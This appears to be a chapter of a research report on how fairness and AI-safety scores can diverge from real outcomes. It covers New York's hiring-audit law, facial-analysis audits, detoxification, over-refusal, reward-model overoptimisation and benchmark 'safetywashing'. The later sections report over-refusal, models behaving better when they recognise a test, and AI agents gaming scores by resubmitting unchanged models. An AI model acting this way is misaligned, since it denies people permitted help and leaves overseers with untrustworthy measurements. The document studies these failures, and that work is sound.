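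The published audits were strikingly favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Hiring software in New York may treat the groups much alike, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Wright and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups but took it down before the students began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

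Selective publication can make a market look fairer even if no tool changes. Suppose ten employers commission audits, and five get a ratio of 0.9 while the other five get 0.7. If all of the first five publish but only one of the others does, five of the six public ratios clear the threshold, although half of the ten tools fall short of it. These employers improve the published results by choosing which ones to publish, much as heart surgeons improved theirs by choosing patients.

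This evidence is suggestive at best. The auditors sell audits, so they have some interest in saying the market is full of biased tools, and nobody has counted the reports that employers withheld. Pooling and the 2% rule could also have kept low ratios out of the published reports without anyone hiding them. But employers' incentive to withhold low ratios is fairly clear. Wright and colleagues put an employer's maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a ratio of 0.7 to risk the fine. The EEOC's plan to withdraw the guidelines behind the threshold may reduce employers' fear of a federal case, though applicants could still use a published ratio in their own lawsuits.

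Even the published audits were little use to job seekers. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through an average of 19 pages before giving up, and fewer than a third of the documents they took for audits were audits. The reports were mostly tables with minimal explanation, and the researchers judged that none of them would have helped an applicant decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood a ratio of 0.75 would still need to compare it with the ratio for the people who would otherwise read the application, which no law requires employers to publish.

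### Who defined the audit

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that build the software. They also disagreed widely about who could call themselves an independent auditor.

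Sixteen people can't represent a whole market, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments on the city's rules, so they were not neutral. But the text of the rules supports their main complaint. The definition covers only software that calculates how much weight to give each piece of information. If a manager sets the weights by hand, the software is exempt, even if the manager chose them to discriminate.

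The people the law was meant to protect had little part in writing these definitions. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments from the city's last round of consultation. Seven came from companies that develop such systems, six from employment law firms and four from auditors. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, but most of these focused on algorithmic accountability in general, and labour unions and other worker advocates were poorly represented. This is some evidence that workers were excluded from the design of a metric. It is weak evidence about causes, because unions may have lacked the time or interest to comment, and better representation would not necessarily have produced a broader rule.

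### Enforcement by complaint

The department has mainly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement over the two years to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

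The 17 problems are only potential violations, and the comparison is limited to companies that had published something. If employers with bad results tended not to publish them, these 32 were probably among the more careful ones, and neither review covered the employers most likely to have bad results.

The Comptroller's staff also called the city's helpline and tried to complain about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and in one case the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. The department has received very few complaints about these tools, but the number of complaints is only a proxy for whether employers obey the law. Applicants are unlikely to complain if the employer never told them about the software, and those who know that software rejected them must still recognise that the law applies and get through to the right office.

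The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better training and closer checks on published audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues had read it as not allowing this.

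The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and a new research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The law firm cites Local Law 144 as an example of the algorithm rules the department enforces. The largest case it describes, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about workers' pay. It is not yet clear whether the new staff will also work on bias audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, which might supply some of the evidence that the audits don't.

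Local Law 144 gave the public a set of ratios where it previously had nothing comparable. Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be to make employers consider what their tools do, and one company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. They also concede that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because an employer that gives up its software goes back to human judgement, which nobody audits.

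### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The case for publishing a bias figure is much stronger in facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The faces in existing test collections were mostly lighter-skinned, so the researchers built their own collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They grouped the faces by skin type and sex.

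Each company's software was right about 90% of the time across all faces. It was wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of the time for darker-skinned women. The average had hidden this gap until a new metric, the error rate for each group, drew attention to a group that had been neglected.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

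| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies improved most for the group they had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, performed about as well as the named companies had before that study, as one would expect if publicity had prompted the improvement. This isn't a proper experiment, though, because Amazon and Kairos have only one measurement each. They might also have been improving from an even worse start, or might have been weaker companies, and five companies are too few to rule this out. Still, the named companies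 had sold software with these errors until outsiders measured them, and all three released better versions within about a year, so it is hard to believe that the study had no effect.

Some of the gain could be score inflation, because the named companies knew which task the researchers would test and what kind of photographs they used. When IBM announced its new version, it reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, on photographs of politicians it had collected to resemble the original set. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% on the original photographs. Different images and settings may account for part of the gap, but a customer who relied on IBM's own test would have thought the problem was almost solved, when the error rate had only halved.

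A stricter check is to use new photographs and different tasks. Raji, Gebru and colleagues did this in *Saving Face* (2020) with pictures of celebrities. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named did well at guessing gender on the new pictures, which suggests that they had not merely fitted their software to one set of parliamentarians. But gaps between groups remained on other tasks, such as estimating age. The improvement on the audited task was therefore largely real but narrow. Car manufacturers responded to crash tests in a similar way when they strengthened the driver's side and left the passenger's side weaker.

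The narrowness matters because guessing gender has less serious consequences than matching faces, which police do when they compare a suspect's photograph with a database. Amazon made this distinction when it disputed Raji and Buolamwini's results. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that Amazon's software matched faces fairly. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 face-matching algorithms from across the industry. Many of them wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

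The facial-analysis figures may have had more effect than the audits under New York's Local Law 144 because Buolamwini and Gebru didn't depend on the companies they tested. They could buy access to the software like any customer, so they needed no permission to test it. They chose the photographs, calculated the error rates and published them without needing the companies' approval. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, hires the auditor, supplies the data and posts the result. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also lets developers decide whether to hire outside evaluators for their assessments of catastrophic risk, though they must disclose how far such evaluators were involved.

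The companies in *Gender Shades* also had an easier problem to fix. They could collect more varied photographs and retrain their software, which would make it work better for darker-skinned women without making it worse for anyone else. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 may not know whether the cause is the software, the job requirements or who applied. Outsiders also usually can't run hiring software themselves, so the method is hard to copy in hiring, where New York tried to require it.

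The facial-analysis benchmark also left out some concerns. It labeled every face male or female, as the companies' software did, so it could not measure the harm to non-binary people, all of whom such software misclassifies. More accurate software would not help them, or reassure people who objected to police use of face recognition regardless of its accuracy and who might have more to fear from a version that worked well.

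Those objections persisted alongside concern about error rates. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended or ruled out sales of theirs to American police. The protests were probably the immediate cause, but campaigners had spent two years citing the audits. IBM and Microsoft had already acknowledged the published gap and worked to reduce it, while Amazon had disputed the audit results for its software. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw its software for guessing gender from faces, even though that software had made the fewest errors among the five companies' products in the 2018 test.

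## Experiments that optimise a model for a safety score

Raji and Buolamwini could only infer what the facial-analysis companies had changed between tests, but researchers who train a model themselves know what they changed. They can improve a safety score and then measure something it leaves out, such as how well the model handles a dialect or whether it still answers harmless questions. Most models in these experiments are much smaller than everyday chatbots, so the experiments are better evidence of what causes an effect in those chatbots than of how large it is.

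### Lowering toxicity scores

Language models learn insults and slurs from the web pages they train on. To get rid of this language, developers have used toxicity classifiers, programs that estimate how likely people are to find a text toxic. One widely used classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It treats a text as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

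In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large collection of English web pages. They then trained new versions after deleting every page whose Perspective toxicity score was above a cutoff. Some versions also had an output filter, which generated up to four continuations of a prompt and kept one that a second classifier rated as safe, or the safest of the four if none was. To test a version, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded whether Perspective rated at least one as probably toxic.

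| Version of the model | Web pages kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Lenient page filter | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Strict page filter | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Strict page filter and output filter | 22% | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, so the lower scores reflected a real improvement. But the scores became less informative as they fell. After strong filtering, Perspective still rated some continuations as likely toxic, but people judged most of these to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's texts that Perspective rated as toxic.

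When toxic texts are rare, most of the texts that even a good classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of a model's 10,000 texts are toxic, the classifier flags 450 of them and 95 harmless texts. If training cuts the number of toxic texts to 20, the classifier flags 18 of them and about 100 harmless ones. Further training to lower the score then mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

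The strict page filter left the model about as good at predicting ordinary text as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and the damage was uneven. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered ones did worse on actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the variety that white Americans typically write.

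In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They used harmless tweets in African American English and versions with the same content in white-aligned English. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method, which steers the model away from toxic wording as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

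The gap widened as detoxification got stronger. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, the ratio was almost 400. Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. They found the detoxified continuations less toxic but often worse written, and quality dropped further when the prompt was in African American English.

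The cause is mainly the labels the classifiers learned from. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators called it offensive significantly less often, so part of the error came from people misreading the dialect. Xu and colleagues describe a second source of error. Many toxic comments name the minorities they attack, so a classifier learns to treat those names as signs of toxicity. Removing the word "gay" therefore lowers the score without removing any abuse, which is the same mistake as training a chatbot to apologise more.

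A biased classifier also can't reliably check whether detoxification was fair. Welbl and colleagues prompted their strictly filtered model with tweets in both dialects. According to Perspective, the model produced toxic text for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found similarly low toxicity in both.

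Prediction measures can err in the opposite direction and hide a bias. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filters, using loss, the logarithm of perplexity:

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(lowest acceptance rate) ÷ number of tokens

If a filter lets through only one in 100 of the texts that mention an actress, the loss per token (a word or part of a word) on a text of 100 tokens can rise by at most 0.046, compared with a loss of about 3.4 for sentences about actresses in the unfiltered model. A filter could block almost all texts about a subject without raising the loss much.

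There is less evidence on newer models. *UniDetox* (2025) tested detoxification methods on models up to Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Placing a safety instruction before the prompt barely reduced toxicity and made the output much less varied. *How AI Fails* (2025) sampled 10,000 tweets in each dialect for a teaching tool that demonstrates classifier bias. Biased labels would mislead the developers of a larger model in the same way, but the 2021 figures are not estimates for today's chatbots.

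### Training a model to refuse

A developer can also prevent harmful output by training a model to decline requests. The model may then refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), just as a classifier can raise false alarms. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* cites research that traces many safety failures to overgeneralisation from words or meanings. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people might refuse to explain how to kill a stalled computer program. Over-refusal is worst for people whose ordinary concerns sound dangerous, such as a nurse who needs to know what dose of a drug is lethal.

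Tests for over-refusal miss some of the people it harms. *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes that existing tests count a refusal as a mistake only if the request is safe. It examines models' refusals to help people evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. For example, a worker might want help discussing her pay with colleagues after her employer has forbidden it with no right to do so. Her request involves breaking a rule, so it doesn't belong in a benchmark of safe prompts, and a model could get a perfect score on that benchmark while refusing to help her.

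Refusals can also become less useful as they become more frequent. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes refusals that draw on psychological research about supportive communication. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) brought models' rates of refusing and of referring people to help close to 100%, but made the replies less relevant. A developer who tracked only refusals and referrals would have missed the drop in relevance. A carefully written prompt improved the overall quality of refusals by 28% without harming performance on other tasks.

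*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured how much a model can gain on a safety benchmark by refusing more. The researchers had AI agents search for training methods that would help Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, resist jailbreaks, which are harmful requests designed to get around safety training. Each team of agents worked on a single benchmark. The researchers separately tested whether the trained model still answered harmless requests, and rejected methods that made it refuse too many. For two of the benchmarks, they reported how the accepted and rejected methods compared.

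| Benchmark | Share of possible improvement, accepted methods | Share of possible improvement, methods rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of the harmless requests, below the 58% minimum. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would usually have preferred the rejected methods.

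The same thing happened when agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to avoid ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The best accepted method achieved 13.3% of the possible improvement on self-harm and 32.5% on harassment and hate. The highest-scoring method achieved 57.8% and 88.3%, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too much. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

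The researchers' limit was strict, though. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 means excessive caution about a request that could be either harmless or harmful, the rejected version scored about 1.9 for over-refusal, compared with 1.0 for the original model. Someone who worries mainly about self-harm might think this a fair trade for such a large improvement. Whether it is depends on whose requests the model would refuse, which can't be determined from an average over all conversations.

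### Optimising against a reward model

A common way to train a chatbot starts with people comparing pairs of replies. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which reply people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement of the general quality of replies, not only their safety, but it lets researchers observe how scores on a proxy and a truer measure diverge as optimisation continues.

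*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure that separation in detail. Asking people to judge replies at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score (the true score) rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score (the proxy score) continued to rise.

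One way to optimise is to generate *n* replies and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Here d measures how far the selected replies depart from what the language model usually writes. The constant α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. The true score is highest when d equals α ÷ (2β). The table uses hypothetical values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

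| Replies to choose from (*n*) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the reply with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 has a lower true score than the one chosen the same way from ten. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, then used it to accurately predict results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself instead of selecting among its replies. For this method, the formula uses β × log d in place of β × d, so the true score turns down more gradually.

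Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. This gave no better true score than stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings. A language model five times as large gained less from the optimisation but exploited the proxy no more than the smaller model did.

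If the scores were normally distributed, random error in the proxy alone could not have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

Collecting fresh human feedback along the way should help. If developers divide the training into *k* rounds and build a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an additional gain in the true score:

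gain = β × d × log k

Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to 100. Gao and colleagues derived this gain by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round, and did not test it.

The experiment's true score came from a model trained on human choices, so the experiment does not measure any difference between what annotators choose and what people need. If annotators mistake African American English for abuse, both the small and the large reward model can learn the same mistake. Speakers of that dialect could then be worse off even while the true score rises.

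*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curve to training methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Correcting for the length of replies did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem just by dropping the reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the effect of more preference data. A developer would need such a law to decide how much feedback to buy.

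### When a model recognises a test

A safety score can also improve because a model behaves better during tests than in use. This requires *evaluation awareness*, which means the model recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

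Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers see it misbehave in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognises 20.6%, they see it misbehave in 7.9%. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls by about a fifth, but users are no safer. The distortion would be larger if the model were especially good at recognising the tests most likely to provoke misbehaviour.

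Writing fresh prompts, the usual check for score inflation, won't reveal that a model has learned to recognise tests if the new prompts look as artificial as the old ones. A rise in awareness doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test would still get an accurate score. Testers therefore also need to compare how the model behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, argue that anyone who makes claims about evaluation awareness should state the conditions, the denominator and the scoring procedure. A rate of 20% means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of and what counted as a sign of awareness.

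In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that measurably increased a model's average score for evaluation awareness, so a method could not win just by making a model more openly aware of the test. An AI judge rated each conversation from 1, for no sign of awareness, to 10, for a model that said unprompted that it was in a test and explained how it knew. Before training, GLM-4-32B averaged 1.000 and Qwen2.5-72B, another open model, averaged 1.002. The ratings depend on what the judge can see in the conversation, so a low average is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of behaviour in tests and in use.

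### Gains that held on other tests

Chen and colleagues' main experiment is evidence that optimising for safety scores can make models safer. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ten failures to reduce, including deception, privacy violations, social bias and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards their score but never saw the test questions.

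The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure secret from the agents, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Another AI model then invented conversations meant to provoke each failure, and the trained models did better on almost every failure at each conversation length. The gains on the secret benchmarks also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These improvements on measures that the agents had not been optimising are the best available evidence against score inflation.

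Using several benchmarks for each failure seems to have been essential. Chen and colleagues combined three to five of them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the improvements together, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one. They also ran a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. The winning method gained 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. An ordinary average of the three scores would be about 20%, whereas the geometric mean would be zero. Jailbreak teams that worked on only one benchmark also gained almost nothing on others.

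The successful methods reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a safeguard against lost abilities, but with 200 prompts it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. General knowledge held up in eight cases and school maths in seven.

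Beyond some point, raising the score also brought little or no further improvement in the audit. The AI auditor rated harmful behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For deception, it gave the untrained model 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. This resembles the weak Goodhart effect that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, so they treat the pattern as an open question. One possibility is that small models could not get much safer with half an hour of training.

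One result does look like score inflation. In a separate run on sycophancy, the researchers accepted only unusual methods. The winner got a higher benchmark score than the main run's winner, but did worse in the audit conversations and was barely better than the untrained model.

The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods that the study reported as successes.

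These successes are narrower than the names of the ten failures suggest. The secret benchmarks tested the same mechanism as the ones the agents optimised for. For deception, both tested whether models lie under pressure, which the researchers regard as a different problem from lying on instruction. The social-bias tests covered gender and race, so they provide no evidence about age, disability or dialect. An Anthropic model conducted and judged the audits, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. Nobody measured harm to users. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. That warning mainly concerns work that is hard to check, whereas Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks.

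Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in earlier models to justify one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to optimise for these failures. They suggest developing software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test, but someone would first have to notice the failure and collect the examples.

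## Reviews of what safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark named after a failure doesn't necessarily measure that failure. Researchers have checked safety benchmarks in two ways. Some compare dozens of models' scores across many benchmarks. Others read the papers that introduced the benchmarks and count how many carefully define what they measure, sample test items and grade responses.

### Comparing safety scores with general ability

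Larger models usually score better on many tests at once, including some labeled as safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as progress in safety. To find out which benchmarks make this easy, they measured how closely scores on each one track a model's general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, including school maths, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests, because models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others. They used each model's sum as its *capabilities score*.

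They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the second and third swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. Unrelated rankings give about 0, and exactly opposite ones give −100%. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

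| Intended subject | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | GPQA, QuALITY | 78%, 89% |
| Coping with altered or misleading text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 82%, 66%, 46% |
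| Bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 33%, 29%, −37% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy test | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP (three subjects) | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general ability. That share depends on which benchmarks they chose to include. For example, they counted GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark because its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Many people would call it a capability test. The figures also come from models that are long out of date, such as Llama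 2 and Mixtral.

The results also vary between measures that share a name, such as calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. Across chatbots, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure that leaves accuracy out correlated at only 20.1%.

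BBQ, a bias benchmark, has a similar problem. One of its questions describes a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't include the answer, so an unbiased model should reply that it can't tell. In the second version, the story includes the answer, and a model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on the second version correlated with capability at 77%. Ren and colleagues say BBQ's creators clearly presented the second version as a check on the ambiguous questions, and criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

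### What newer models show

Studies of newer models have repeated parts of this analysis. General ability still explains most of the differences between models on capability tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten such tests.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. This doesn't prove any of them wrong, since two benchmarks can reasonably define bias in different ways. But when models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, the order was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues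 also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company can therefore report progress on bias after improving its model's reasoning, and people who face other kinds of bias learn little from the score.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reached a compatible result using eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One factor was strictness about refusing, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of over-refusal at the other. It was almost unrelated to a second factor, which included TruthfulQA. Averaging such benchmarks into one safety score therefore means choosing, explicitly or not, how much weight to give strictness relative to truthfulness.

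More capable models do not reliably behave better. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone models are to dangerous behaviour when they act as agents, found a correlation of about 10% between general quality and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest general ratings but one of the worst results on this test. Claude 4 Sonnet was also rated highly, but was much less prone to dangerous behaviour than most models rated above it.

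Many of these correlations are less certain than they look. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had an 85% correlation with general knowledge across nine models, but 16% across 20. The correlation between R-Judge and a test of harmful tasks was −64% with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 2% with 18.

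Ren and colleagues used only slightly more models. By a rough calculation, an observed correlation of 33% across 26 models is compatible with a true correlation of about −10% to 65%, so the bias benchmarks may track capability more than the table suggests. For an observed correlation of 81%, the range is about 60% to 92%, so TruthfulQA's link to capability among those models is fairly certain. The true ranges are wider still because models from the same family resemble each other.

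The capabilities score adds some uncertainty because it is a principal component, which includes some of each test's error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes factor models, which separate this error from what the tests have in common.

### Some safety may come with capability

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. A chatbot that knows more medicine is less likely to recommend a fatal dose, and a test that detects the difference measures something patients care about, even if its scores closely match exam results. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They go too far when they explain their method, saying that a high correlation means a benchmark likely measures capability rather than a distinct safety attribute. Later they allow that such a benchmark may capture a real safety property, and advise safety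 researchers to work on something else because ordinary development will probably improve that property.

That is sensible advice about where to put effort, as long as the improvement reaches everyone. If larger models gave much better medical answers in English but only slightly better ones in Hausa, an English benchmark would still correlate strongly with capability. A researcher who followed the advice would stop working on a problem that Hausa speakers still had.

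The correlation could also arise without any direct link between capability and safety, because the richest companies may train the most capable models and also do the most safety work. Ren and colleagues count it as a success when a safety technique spreads so widely that safety improves with scale. But by their measure, that success would make the benchmark that recorded it look more suitable for safetywashing.

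They also point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

The method is most useful for judging how much credit safety work deserves. Suppose a company's new model scores ten points higher on TruthfulQA, and its greater general ability would predict a rise of nine. The company can truthfully say that the model repeats fewer misconceptions, and users benefit from all ten points, but only one point could be evidence of separate safety work. The score also doesn't show whether the model is safer overall, because the same gain in ability probably brought more knowledge useful for weapons. And TruthfulQA measures whether answers are correct, so it could miss a model that has the correct information but conceals it in other situations.

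### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Correlations between benchmarks can't reveal a danger that none of them covers. Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps by reading 210 safety benchmarks from machine learning, language and AI ethics conferences and a preprint library. They coded the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing at about 160, and they continued to 210 to confirm this. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

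| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only known, predefined risks | 170 |
| Rely mainly or only on the share of replies that pass or fail | 166 |
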